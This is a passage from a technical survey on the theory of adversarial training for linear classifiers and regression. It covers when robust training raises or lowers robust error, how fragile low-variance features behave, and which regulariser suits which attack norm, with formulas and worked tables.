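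In all these examples, a suitable training budget lowers the robust error or leaves it unchanged. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, construct a case in which every increase in the training budget raises the robust error. The first coordinate of each input equals +r/2 or −r/2, depending on the label, and the other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. A classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

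The student has fewer examples than noise coordinates, so the noise alone can separate the training set by chance, with some margin γ. The classifier with the largest smallest margin combines both sources of separation. It gives the first coordinate a weight proportional to r/2 − ε_t, and the noise direction a weight proportional to γ. Robust training makes the signal look weaker than it is without touching the noise, and the student shifts its weight to the noise. For noise of variance 1, the robust error is

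E_rob = Φ(−(r/2 − ε_g)(r/2 − ε_t)/γ),

which rises with ε_t at every test budget. Setting ε_g = 0 shows that the clean error rises as well.

Clarysse and colleagues illustrate this with d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12, and the robust error rises with the training budget in all five runs. At these values, γ is about 4.4. Against an attack of 4.5, the formula predicts a robust error of 2 per cent for an ordinary student and 30 per cent for a student trained with the same budget. The clean error rises from practically zero to 2 per cent. The robustly trained student relies less on the coordinate under attack, but more on noise.

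The theorem holds for finite n and d, provided d − 1 > n. It also covers ℓ1 attacks with a budget below r/2, since the worst such attack uses its whole budget on one coordinate.

The same reversal appears in image classifiers under attacks that hide part of the object. Clarysse and colleagues trained a network on small subsets of the CIFAR10 image collection to resist black masks of 2 × 2 pixels, and its robust error was higher than with ordinary training. With more images, robust training was better. They also pasted photographs of water birds and land birds onto new backgrounds and attacked only the bird. When the attack changed the bird's lighting, robust training did worse than ordinary training with fewer than 200 images and better with more. When the attack added motion blur, robust training did worse with 20 images and better with 50.

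They chose the learning rate and weight decay to minimise robust error on separate data, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the robust error higher still, as the mechanism predicts. However, these attacks are visible and remove information about the class, so the experiments do not show that robust training fails against small ℓp perturbations when images are scarce.

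### Fitting noiseless data exactly

Scarce data allow the student to fit the training set exactly, and this can damage robustness even without label noise or robust training. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, consider regression with noiseless labels and a teacher of length 1. The attacker may move inputs only at right angles to the teacher, which never changes the correct output. Let A be the student's squared error along the teacher's direction and B the squared length of its component at right angles to the teacher. The clean risk is A + B, and the robust risk is

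A + (1 + ε_g²)B + 2√(2/π) ε_g √(B(A + B)).

The attack makes B more costly than A. A ridge penalty shrinks the student, which increases A and reduces B. Donhauser and colleagues use random matrix theory to calculate both terms in the high-dimensional limit. With four weights per example and ε_g = 0.4, their formulas give these values:

| | A | B | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
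| Ridge penalty of 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The penalty raises the clean risk and lowers the robust risk. Without it, the student is less robust than a model that predicts zero for every input, which has clean and robust risks of 1. The component B arises because there are too few training inputs to distinguish the teacher's direction from others that fit equally well. The usual explanation for a penalty's benefit, that it suppresses label noise, does not apply here because the labels have no noise.

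Donhauser and colleagues study classifiers trained robustly with a ridge penalty, under an ℓ∞ attack and with a teacher that uses a single coordinate. They derive the limiting errors using Gordon's theorem. In simulations with eight weights per example, weakening the penalty past the point where the student correctly classifies every attacked training example raises both the clean and robust errors.

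The effect does not seem to come from the attack acting as label noise. Perturbations of the size used carry about 8 per cent of the training inputs across the true boundary, but repeating the experiment with perturbations that never cross it gave similar robust errors. The proposed explanation, a conjecture supported by simulations, is that an exact fit must give even the hardest example a large margin, which forces the student to spread its weight over many coordinates. Consistent with this, deliberately flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible lowered the robust error of students trained without a penalty, though a well-chosen penalty worked better.

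### When more data make an exact fit less robust

Exact fitting has a different drawback when the labels are noisy. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) drop the linear model and let the true function be any function of a given smoothness. The number of input coordinates d stays fixed while n grows. They study how low the worst-case robust risk can be for any method that reproduces each training label to within a tolerance.

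An attacker who can move an input by r can often bring it onto a training point, where the fitted function reproduces that point's noise. The number of training points within reach is of order nrᵈ. For a small fixed tolerance, this adds a term of order nrᵈ to the robust risk when nrᵈ is small. The risk stops converging to zero when nrᵈ reaches order 1, and grows like log(nrᵈ) when nrᵈ is larger. Unless r is tiny, avoiding this damage requires a tolerance of order √(log n). Without an attack, exact fitting need not slow convergence, because a function can have narrow spikes at the training points and be accurate everywhere else.

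Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, since each added example gives the attacker another spike to aim at. In one simulation, inputs lie between −2 and 2, the noise variance is 0.5 and r = 0.1. Increasing n from 80 to 300 raised the robust risk of a method that fits the training data exactly from 1.23 to 2.25, but lowered that of a smooth method from 0.19 to 0.12. The attacker can reach about 4 training points when n = 80 and 15 when n = 300. The largest squared noise value among that many points averages 1.2 and 2.2 respectively, close to the risks of the method that fits exactly.

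They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the data, the clean error rose from 0.60 to 0.68, and the robust error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The robust error grew less with seven predictors, as the theory suggests, because training points lie farther apart in higher dimensions.

### Effects by data regime

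The following table compares robust and ordinary training for the linear classifiers above. In the mixture rows, the coordinates are independent with equal variance, and the penalty is zero or nearly zero.

| Data | Attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, robustly separable | Euclidean | unchanged | unchanged |
| Signal coordinate plus noise, n < d − 1 | along the signal | rises | rises |
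| Mixture, moderate α above the threshold | Euclidean | falls | falls |
| Mixture, moderate α above the threshold | ℓ∞ | falls at small budgets, rises at large ones | falls at a well-chosen budget |
| Mixture, unlimited | Euclidean | unchanged | unchanged |
| Mixture, unlimited | ℓ∞ | rises | falls if the budgets match |

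## Features that are useful but easily attacked

The two kinds of training reach the same errors with plentiful data only when all features have the same variance and are equally exposed to attack. In most data, some features vary a lot and others hardly at all, and an attacker can often change the low-variance features as easily as the high-variance ones. A classifier that relies on low-variance features may be accurate but easy to fool, and more data will not correct this.

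### The Block Feature Model

Tanner and colleagues study this case with the Block Feature Model, which sorts the coordinates into blocks and treats all coordinates in a block alike. Block ℓ contains a fraction f_ℓ of the coordinates and has four further parameters:

- ψ_ℓ, the variance of its coordinates;
- t_ℓ, the mean squared weight that the teacher gives them;
- Υ_ℓ, the strength of the test attack on them;
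- Δ_ℓ, the strength of the defence, meaning the training attack on them.

Υ_ℓ and Δ_ℓ are diagonal entries of the two attack matrices, so a larger entry lets the attacker move the corresponding coordinates further. Tanner and colleagues swap Υ and Δ in their verbal description of the parameters, but their equations use them as described here. They scale each matrix to a fixed trace, so a defence divides a fixed amount of protection among the blocks, and the training budget ε_t sets the defence's overall strength.

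The self-consistent equations keep the same form. Setting ω_j = ψ_ℓ and s_j = Δ_ℓ for every coordinate j in block ℓ turns their averages over coordinates into averages over blocks.

### Usefulness and robustness

Work on neural networks, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, had already distinguished useful features from robust ones. A useful feature correlates with the label, and a robust feature still does so after an attack. Tanner and colleagues turn both ideas into averages of the teacher's margin. The usefulness U is the average margin without an attack, and the robustness R is the average margin after the worst attack within the test budget:

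U = E[y w⋆·x]/√d = √(2/π) ρ/√(ρ + τ²),

R = U − ε_g √a, where a is the sum of f_ℓ Υ_ℓ t_ℓ over all blocks.

Usefulness U and robustness R both grow with the length of the teacher's weight vector, but that length doesn't affect the teacher's predictions, so only the ratios U/√ρ and R/√ρ matter for the errors. A student that has converged to the teacher's direction has clean error arccos(√(π/2) U/√ρ)/π, and the attacker can shift its standardised score by (U − R)/√ρ. Usefulness therefore sets the level at which clean error stops falling as data accumulate, and the gap between usefulness and robustness determines how many inputs remain vulnerable.

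The same definitions apply to a single block if the sums in the margin run over that block alone. Its usefulness is

U_ℓ = √(2/π) f_ℓ ψ_ℓ t_ℓ/√(ρ + τ²),

and its robustness is U_ℓ − ε_g √(f_ℓ Υ_ℓ t_ℓ). The variance ψ_ℓ appears only in the first term. If a block has a tenth of the variance of another, the teacher needs ten times the squared weight on it to get the same usefulness, and this multiplies the attacker's shift by √10, or about 3.2.

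### A two-block example

In this example, two blocks of equal size have variances 1 and 0.1. The teacher's mean squared weights are 1 and 10 respectively, so both blocks contribute equally to the label. There is no label noise, the attack is uniform (Υ = 1 in both blocks) and the test budget is ε_g = 0.5.

Both blocks have a usefulness of 0.40. The high-variance block is barely robust, with a robustness of 0.05. The low-variance block is fragile, with a robustness of −0.72, so its average margin has the wrong sign after an attack.

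The teacher has a clean error of zero, an attack ratio of √5.5 (about 2.35) and a robust error of 75.9 per cent. A student that ignores the fragile block loses half of the signal, so its clean error is 25 per cent, but its attack ratio is 1 and its robust error is only 47.8 per cent.

Students between these two have the teacher's weights on the robust block and c times the teacher's weights on the fragile block. Their alignment is (1 + c)/√(2(1 + c²)) and their attack ratio is √((1 + 10c²)/(1 + c²)).

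| Factor c on the fragile weights | Attack ratio ϰ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35 | 0 | 75.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 10.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.16 | 18.7% | 47.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 21.8% | 46.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 25.0% | 47.8% |

The robust error is lowest at c ≈ 0.10. No linear classifier has a lower robust error, because copying the teacher's pattern within each block gives the best alignment for any division of weight between the blocks. The teacher's direction is far from this optimum, so no linear classifier minimizes both clean and robust error, even when the distribution is known exactly.

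Ordinary training with unlimited data finds the teacher and uses both blocks. Neural networks may depend even more on fragile features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) models an input as a set of patches, each containing noise plus either a robust or a non-robust feature of the input's class. In this setting, a network under standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, so the attack fools it by replacing them with those of another class.

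### Dividing the defence between the blocks

For unlimited data, the self-consistent equations simplify enough to show what robust training does to each block. The estimation noise and the ridge penalty no longer matter, and the student's weights are the teacher's multiplied by

1/(1 + ηΔ_ℓ/ψ_ℓ), with η = P̂/V̂,

apart from a common factor that does not affect predictions. At ε_t = 0, η is zero and the student points in the teacher's direction. As the training budget approaches the largest usable one, the weights shrink towards zero and η goes to infinity.

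Shrinkage depends on the ratio Δ_ℓ/ψ_ℓ, so a uniform defence already shrinks the fragile weights most. In the example, with η = 0.46, it multiplies the robust weights by 0.69 and the fragile weights by 0.18.

The next table compares three defences on the two-block example, with the hinge loss, unlimited data and a training budget of 0.3. Each defence has an average strength of 1. The last column gives the smallest factor c that each defence can reach at any budget.

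| Defence (robust block, fragile block) | Factor c | Clean error | Robust error | Smallest c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 75.9% | – |
| Mostly robust features (4/3, 2/3) | 0.43 | 12.1% | 56.3% | 0.2 |
| Uniform (1, 1) | 0.26 | 16.8% | 49.3% | 0.1 |
| Mostly fragile features (2/3, 4/3) | 0.17 | 19.7% | 47.0% | 0.05 |

All three defences reduce robust error, even the one that concentrates on the wrong block, but lower robust error always comes with higher clean error. With two blocks and unlimited data, every defence moves the student along the same curve, shown in the previous table. The defences differ in how far a given budget moves the student along that curve and in the furthest point they can reach.

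If one also chooses the best budget for each defence, their robust errors differ little. The lowest robust error is 46.5 per cent for both the uniform defence and the one that favours fragile features, and 47.6 per cent for the one that favours robust features. A uniform defence with the attack's budget of 0.5 gives 46.6 per cent.

Tanner and colleagues computed the errors for a robust block with variance 5 and a fragile block with variance 0.2, with equal teacher weights. With these values the robust block is 25 times as useful as the fragile one, although they describe the two as equally useful. They used the logistic loss with a little label noise, a uniform attack with ε_g = 0.2, and defences that protect one block twice as strongly as the other. At large sample ratios, protecting the fragile features gave the lowest robust error and the highest clean error, and the uniform defence gave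 similar results. Protecting the robust features left the boundary error high. The ordering was the same when training used the fast-gradient attack, which takes less compute, but the gaps between the defences were wider. A similar pattern appeared on the image collections CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Tanner and colleagues call uniform protection "an inherently effective defence mechanism". For a uniform attack and unlimited data, a general argument supports this, including with more than two blocks. Maximising wᵀΣw⋆ with both wᵀΣw and the student's size under the test attack held fixed gives the best alignment available at a given attack ratio. The solution has the same form as the trained weights above, with Δ_ℓ replaced by Υ_ℓ, so a defence with the same shape as the attack gives the best accuracy possible at the level of robustness it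 reaches.

However, such a defence may not lower c enough. Against an attack of ε_g = 1, the best student in the example has c ≈ 0.03 and a robust error of 70.6 per cent. The uniform defence cannot bring c below 0.1, where the robust error is 71.6 per cent. Only a defence tilted strongly towards the fragile block can lower c further.

### When a shift of defence lowers robust error

Proposition 4.2 of Tanner and colleagues describes the effect of slightly changing how the defence is divided between two blocks when data are plentiful. According to the proof, moving defence towards the robust block lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error, and moving it towards the fragile block does the opposite. The printed statement of the proposition has these signs reversed. The example agrees with the proof, since more defence on the robust block leaves c closer to 1.

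Moving defence to the fragile block lowers both the alignment ϑ and the attack ratio ϰ. Robust error falls only if dϰ/dϑ, the change in attack ratio per unit change in alignment as the defence shifts, exceeds the threshold given under "When the attack ratio depends on direction". The condition printed with the proposition omits this derivative, so it cannot be right in general. The threshold is infinite when ε_g is zero, as it should be, because robust error then equals clean error and losing alignment cannot reduce it.

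In the example, the uniform defence with ε_t = 0.3 leaves c at 0.26. There dϰ/dϑ is 3.5, above the threshold of 1.0, so shifting some defence to the fragile block lowers the robust error. At c = 0.05, dϰ/dϑ is 0.66, below the threshold of 1.43, so shrinking the fragile weights further raises the robust error. The attacker gains little from the few fragile weights that remain, while the student still gets some signal from them.

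### Power-law spectra

The variances in natural images fall off gradually, roughly as a power law, rather than dividing sharply into two blocks. To imitate this, Tanner and colleagues make every coordinate its own block and give coordinate j a variance proportional to j^(−β), scaled so that the total variance is the same for every β. The teacher's weights have the same typical size in every coordinate, and the attack and defence are uniform.

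With plentiful data and ordinary training, the errors do not depend on β. The student then points in the teacher's direction, so the error formulas contain only ρ, a and the noise level. With equal teacher weights, ρ depends only on the total variance, and a does not depend on the variances. Under ordinary training, a steep spectrum is therefore no more vulnerable than a flat one.

Robust training does depend on β. Tanner and colleagues calculate that a larger training budget lowers the boundary error and raises the clean error even at high sample ratios. They also calculate that the robust error after robust training falls as the spectrum gets steeper. A steep spectrum has many coordinates that add almost nothing to the score, but an attacker can exploit the weight on each of them.

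Deleting low-variance coordinates from the teacher shows roughly how large the effect is. With 1,000 coordinates, equal teacher weights, no label noise and an attack of ε_g = 0.2, the full teacher has a robust error of 15.9 per cent for every β.

| Exponent β | Coordinates kept | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1,000 | 0 | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| 2.5 | 10 | 3.9% | 4.7% |

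For β = 1.5, the first 100 coordinates account for 95 per cent of the variance, and for β = 2.5 the first 10 account for 99 per cent. With a flat spectrum, deleting coordinates would lower the alignment without changing the attack ratio, so it could only do harm.

### Defences that cost no accuracy

So far the attack has been uniform across features. If an attacker can change only some features, the student may be able to avoid the attack by relying less on those features. Whether this reduces accuracy depends on whether the teacher uses them.

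Tanner and colleagues split an attack direction into a part along the teacher and a part orthogonal to it. If the coordinates have equal variance, a student can ignore the orthogonal part without increasing its clean error. Estimation noise still gives a student trained on finite data some weight in the orthogonal part, and defending against attacks in that part shrinks this weight. They call an attack defendable if the clean error stays roughly constant as the defence gets stronger.

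With finite data, such a defence can even lower the clean error. Suppose that all coordinates have variance 1, that the teacher gives half of them zero weight, and that the attacker can change only that half. A large training budget sets the student's weights on those coordinates to zero, which is equivalent to deleting them and doubles the number of examples per remaining weight. With the hinge loss, label noise τ = 0.5 and 50 examples per weight, the clean error falls from 15.4 to 15.1 per cent. The robust error against an attack of 0.5 falls from about 17.5 to 15.1 per cent, the same as the clean error, because the attacker can change only coordinates that the student no longer uses.

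Defending features that the teacher does use has a price. Suppose now that the attacked block carries nine tenths of the signal and that an untouched block with the same variance carries the rest. There is no label noise, data are unlimited, and the test budget is again 0.5. Raising the training budget gradually shrinks the student's weights on the attacked block:

| Factor on the attacked weights | Clean error | Robust error |
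|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 32.2% |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | 33.9% |
| 0 | 39.8% | 39.8% |

As the training budget grows, the clean error rises, but the robust error first falls and then rises. The robust error is lowest at an intermediate budget, where the student keeps about 40 per cent of the attacked block's weight. A budget large enough to remove the block altogether makes the student immune to the attack, but its robust error is then higher than with no defence, because the remaining features are too weak to predict the label well.

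Tanner and colleagues write that the part of an attack along the teacher cannot be "regularised away". Regularisation indeed cannot remove the conflict with clean error, but the table shows that defending useful but easily attacked features can still lower the robust error. Clean error rises because the defence shrinks the attacked part of the weight vector more than the rest, which turns the student away from the teacher. Tanner and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the vector becoming shorter, which reduces its overlap with the teacher, but length alone has no effect on a classifier.

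When the attack is exactly along the teacher and the coordinates are independent with equal variance, a student trained on unlimited data stays aligned with the teacher at every usable budget. This is because the training loss is convex and does not change when the student's component orthogonal to the teacher is reversed. The defence therefore changes only the student's length, which affects neither clean nor robust error. A slightly misaligned student would have a lower robust error, but the defence does not produce one.

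The theorem of Tanner and colleagues does not cover this extreme case, because it requires attack and defence matrices that do not depend on the teacher's individual weights. Their numerical comparison therefore uses attacks that are aligned with the teacher, or orthogonal to it, only on average. The coordinates are split into blocks of 1 and 99 per cent, with 100 examples per weight, and the defence has the same shape as the attack. Defending the orthogonal features barely raised the clean error, whereas defending the aligned ones produced a clear tradeoff. Defending the orthogonal features still produced a small tradeoff at low training budgets, because the orthogonality holds only on average.

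## Choosing the regulariser to match the attack

Robust training shrinks a student's weights much as a penalty does, and for some losses and attacks a well-chosen penalty can replace it. In general, though, the training attack has other effects too, and the best penalty to combine with it depends on the attack's norm, its budget and the amount of data.

### Robust regression as a penalty

In linear regression, the worst-case squared error on a training example is (|rᵢ| + ε_t D(w))², where rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the residual. Summing over the training set and expanding gives

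Σ rᵢ² + 2ε_t D(w) Σ|rᵢ| + n ε_t² D(w)².

The first term is ordinary least squares, and the other two penalise the dual norm D(w). For an ℓ∞ attack, D(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty used in the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. For a Euclidean attack, D(w) is the length of w, whose square is the ridge penalty.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compared robust training with lasso and ridge regression on data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict disease progression. As the ℓ∞ budget grew, the weights followed almost the same paths as under a growing lasso penalty, and many became exactly zero. Euclidean robust training resembled ridge regression, except that all its weights collapsed to zero at a budget of about 0.3, whereas ridge regression shrinks them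 gradually.

The strength of the middle term depends on the residuals, so it usually changes with w. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, identified a case in which it stays constant. If all outputs are positive, each input variable sums to zero over the training set, and D(w) is too small for any prediction to exceed its output, then every residual is positive and the residuals sum to Σyᵢ regardless of w. A robust student that meets these conditions also solves a lasso problem (for ℓ∞ attacks) or a ridge problem (for Euclidean attacks) with some penalty strength. The result does not cover models with a freely fitted intercept, because the best intercept leaves residuals of both signs.

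In robust training, the penalty strengthens automatically as label noise increases, because noise makes the residuals larger. In the usual theory of the lasso, the penalty should be proportional to the noise level, so one has to estimate that level first. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proved that an ℓ∞ budget of order √(log d/n), chosen without knowing the noise level, gives an error bound of the same order as a lasso tuned to that level.

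### Exact fits at nonzero budgets

The absolute residuals in robust regression also make some residuals exactly zero, just as the absolute weights in the lasso make some weights exactly zero. No penalty on the weights reproduces this effect.

A single training example shows this. Let x have length 1 and y = 1, and let the student have the form w = ax. Under a Euclidean attack with budget ε_t, the robust loss is (|1 − a| + ε_t|a|)². It is lowest at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε_t < 1, and at a = 0 when ε_t > 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa², so its solution a = 1/(1 + λ) falls continuously from 1 towards 0 as λ increases from 0.

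When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors can fit the training data exactly. As its penalty vanishes, ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) showed that robust training returns the one with the smallest dual norm at every attack budget below some positive threshold. The 2023 paper gives this threshold as 1/(n maxᵢ|aᵢ|), where the vector a maximises a·y subject to the attack norm of Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ being at most 1.

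In the Gaussian regression example with α = 0.5 and equally strong signal and noise, the threshold for a Euclidean attack is about 0.24 at d = 1,000 and 0.20 at d = 10,000. It goes to zero like 1/√(log n), because a single unusual example is enough to prevent an exact fit to every example. In the high-dimensional limit, a small fixed budget therefore leaves nearly all, but not all, examples fitted exactly.

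### Distributionally robust regression

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) places robust regression within distributionally robust optimisation, a larger family of methods in which the adversary replaces the whole training distribution with a nearby one. Here "nearby" means close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

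If only the inputs can move, the worst case amounts to giving each training example its own budget tᵢ, subject to

(average of tᵢᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ ε_t,

where k ≥ 2 is the order of the Wasserstein distance. For k = ∞, every example receives the full budget, which is ordinary robust training. For k = 2, the attacker does best by dividing the budget in proportion to the residuals, and the objective becomes

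(√(average of rᵢ²) + ε_t D(w))².

Under ℓ∞ attacks, minimising the average worst-case squared error for k = 2 is equivalent to the square-root lasso, a 2011 method that does not need an estimate of the noise. Suppose two residuals are 1 and 3, with D(w) = 1 and ε_t = 1. For k = ∞, the average worst-case squared error is 10. For k = 2, the attacker perturbs the first example by 0.45 and the second by 1.34, and the average is 10.5.

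Stefansson and colleagues proved that every order k ≥ 2 allows tuning without knowing the noise. They also found that the threshold for exact fitting is the same for every k above 2, and usually higher for k = 2. In the Gaussian example, the threshold for k = 2 is about 0.77 and does not shrink as d grows, because it depends on the sum of the aᵢ² instead of the largest |aᵢ|. Stefansson and colleagues leave the limit of fixed n/d to future work, and their error bounds do not show which k predicts best.

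### Why tuning a ridge penalty is not enough

In classification, the training attack lowers every margin by s = ε_t √(wᵀSw/d). For a smooth loss and a small budget,

g(t − s) ≈ g(t) − s g′(t) + ½s² g″(t).

Summed over the examples, the correction has one term proportional to √(wᵀSw) and another proportional to wᵀSw, with coefficients that depend on the margins. Tanner and colleagues derive an approximate objective of this form by expanding the logistic loss around zero for examples whose attacked margins are negative. Minimising it gave errors qualitatively similar to those of robust training, but the calculation was less numerically stable.

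If the coordinates have equal variance and the attack is Euclidean, both terms penalise only the length of w. A ridge penalty of the right strength can then replace the training attack for the hinge loss but, as noted earlier, not for the logistic loss. The training objective shows why. Let c = ‖w‖/√d, and let uᵢ = yᵢw·xᵢ/‖w‖ be the margin of example i per unit of weight length. At a given length, the student's direction minimises Σ g(c(uᵢ − ε_t)), which is

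- c Σ max(ε_t + 1/c − uᵢ, 0) for the hinge loss,
- Σ log(1 + e^(c(ε_t − uᵢ))) for the logistic loss.

With the hinge loss, the direction depends only on ε_t + 1/c. A stronger ridge penalty reduces c, so it has the same effect as a larger training budget. With the logistic loss, c determines how sharply the loss bends and ε_t determines where. A ridge penalty changes only c, which explains why Tanner and colleagues could not remove the effect of the training budget by tuning λ.

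### Equations for other attacks and penalties

In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, published in a journal in April 2026, Vilucchio and colleagues allow any ℓp attack with p > 1 and replace the ridge penalty with λΣ|wⱼ|^r for any r ≥ 1. They assume independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance and prove their equations with Gordon's theorem.

The half of the self-consistent equations that contains the loss changes only in the size of the margin shift, which becomes ε_t P^(1/p′), where P is the average of |wⱼ|^p′. In the other half, each weight now behaves like the minimiser of a function of one variable,

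½V̂w² − γⱼw + λ|w|^r + P̂|w|^p′, with γⱼ = m̂w⋆ⱼ + √q̂ ζⱼ.

The number γⱼ combines signal and noise from the training set, and the last two terms are the chosen penalty and the one created by the training attack. An ℓ∞ attack has p′ = 1, and the minimiser is then explicit for the two most common penalties:

- ridge (r = 2): wⱼ = sign(γⱼ) max(|γⱼ| − P̂, 0)/(V̂ + 2λ),
- ℓ1 (r = 1): wⱼ = sign(γⱼ) max(|γⱼ| − P̂ − λ, 0)/V̂.

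Robust training against ℓ∞ attacks sets small weights to zero even with a ridge penalty. An ℓ1 penalty raises the cutoff below which this happens, so more weights become zero.

The journal version corrects two errors in the 2024 preprint, which omits a square in the equation for q and gives the budget for ellipsoidal attacks the wrong scaling with dimension. The journal version still has the misprinted factor in the equation for P̂.

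### Scarce data and ℓ∞ attacks

Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties with r = 1, 2 and 3 under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 in both training and testing. They used the logistic loss without label noise and tuned λ separately for each curve. With few examples per weight, the ℓ1 penalty gave the lowest robust error. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions, averaged over 10 random data sets, matched the predictions.

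The advantage comes from the boundary error, which vanishes with α only under the ℓ1 penalty. In the formulas for the weights under a ridge penalty, the cutoff P̂ is α ε_t E[h] and the noise in γⱼ has standard deviation √(α E[h²]), so the cutoff is at most ε_t√α times that standard deviation. As α goes to zero, training therefore sets almost no weights to zero, and the rest look like draws from a Gaussian. With an ℓ1 penalty, the student has at most n nonzero weights, so its attack ratio is at most √(n/d) = √α.

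For ε = 0.2, the limits as α goes to zero are:

| Penalty | Attack ratio ϰ | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (r = 1) | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Ridge (r = 2) | 0.80 | 6.3% | 56.3% |
| r = 3 | 0.92 | 7.3% | 57.3% |

Vilucchio and colleagues found the same distinction by fitting power laws to numerical solutions at ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.001. Their fits imply that ϰ falls roughly like α^0.51 with the ℓ1 penalty and stays constant with the other two. But they also show that alignment with the teacher falls like α^0.91 under the ℓ1 penalty and only like α^0.50 under the ridge penalty, so the ℓ1 student learns less from very small samples.

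A classifier that gives every input the same answer also has a robust error of 50 per cent, so in the extreme limit the ℓ1 penalty only keeps the student from doing worse than such a classifier. The comparison is more useful at moderate sample ratios. For α between 0.1 and 1 and budgets up to about 0.5, the difference in robust error ranges from roughly 4 percentage points in favour of ridge to 10 points in favour of ℓ1. The advantage of ℓ1 is largest when the budget is large and data are scarce.

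Ellipsoidal attacks give a similar result. If the attack's dual norm is √(wᵀSw), the matching penalty is wᵀSw, which shrinks the weights most exposed to the attack the most. Vilucchio and colleagues tested this penalty on two equal blocks of features, with entries of S in the ratio 2.5 to 1. It gave a lower robust error than a ridge penalty, and a penalty with the ratio reversed gave the highest. As α goes to zero, the attack ratios for the matching, ridge and reversed penalties approach 0.83, 1 and 1.14 respectively. The paper's attack matrix corresponds to S⁻¹ in the definition of the attack but to S in the self-consistent equations, so the matching penalty appears in the paper as the inverse of the attack matrix.

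### The best exponent between 2 and 1

Vilucchio and colleagues calculated the robust error for regularisers with exponents r from 1 to 3, at α = 1, without label noise and with the best λ for each exponent. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best exponent was close to 2 (ridge) for very small budgets and moved smoothly to 1 (ℓ1) as the budget grew. At intermediate budgets, an exponent between 1 and 2 gave a lower robust error than either ridge or ℓ1.

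A simpler case shows how this happens. Take ordinary training with a very strong penalty, so that all weights are small and every example pulls equally hard. For r > 1, each weight is then proportional to |γⱼ|^(1/(r−1)), with the sign of γⱼ. The exponent r = 2 keeps the weights in proportion to γⱼ, smaller exponents exaggerate the differences between them, and larger exponents even them out. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian, proportional weights have the best alignment, but more unequal weights have a lower attack ratio. For α = 1 and no label noise, the errors are:

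| Exponent r | Attack ratio ϰ | Clean error | Robust, ε_g = 0.2 | Robust, ε_g = 0.4 | Robust, ε_g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 29.5% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 28.6% | 35.2% | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| 1.75 | 0.72 | 28.8% | 34.8% | 41.2% | 47.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 30.5% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 45.4% |
| 1.33 | 0.41 | 34.0% | 37.3% | 40.7% | 44.2% |

The best exponent in the table falls from 2 without an attack to 1.75, 1.5 and 1.33 as the attack budget grows. Going from 2 to 1.75 raises clean error by only 0.2 points, so even a weak attack justifies a small change. Reducing the exponent further loses more accuracy and is worthwhile only against stronger attacks.

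The best r is different for other attacks. An ℓ3/2 attack has the dual exponent p′ = 3, which makes unequal weights more vulnerable. At α = 0.1, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the best r for this attack moves up towards 3 as the budget grows. Under ℓ∞ attacks at the same α, the trend towards r = 1 was the same whether they tuned λ or kept it fixed.

### What the Rademacher bound can and cannot show

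A general upper bound also points to the dual norm. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in a given class can fit random labels. One gives each training input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the classifier in the class whose scores agree best with these labels, and averages the agreement over many random labellings. With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier in the class satisfies

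E_rob ≤ (share of training examples with attacked margin at most 1) + 2𝓡 + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)),

where 𝓡 is the complexity of the class under attack. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that 𝓡 is at most the complexity without an attack plus

(ε/(2√n)) × (largest D(w) in the class).

A penalty limits the size of the weight vectors in the class. To keep the last term small, the penalty should exclude vectors with a large dual norm. Under an ellipsoidal attack, if the class wᵀAw ≤ W² is just large enough to contain the teacher, the largest D(w) in the class is at least D(w⋆). The two are equal for every possible teacher only if A is proportional to S. By the same reasoning, an ℓ1 penalty suits ℓ∞ attacks.

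This argument holds for any input distribution, but it is too coarse to choose a penalty in the high-dimensional limit. One example has n = d = 1,000, Gaussian inputs and teacher weights, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2/√d, and each class just large enough to contain the teacher. With scores divided by √d, the attack term is only about 0.003 for both the ridge and the ℓ1 class, while the complexity without an attack is about 1.0 for the ridge class and 2.7 for the ℓ1 class. The bound therefore exceeds 1 in both cases, so it does not constrain the error rate, and it is lower for the ridge class unless the training term differs greatly.

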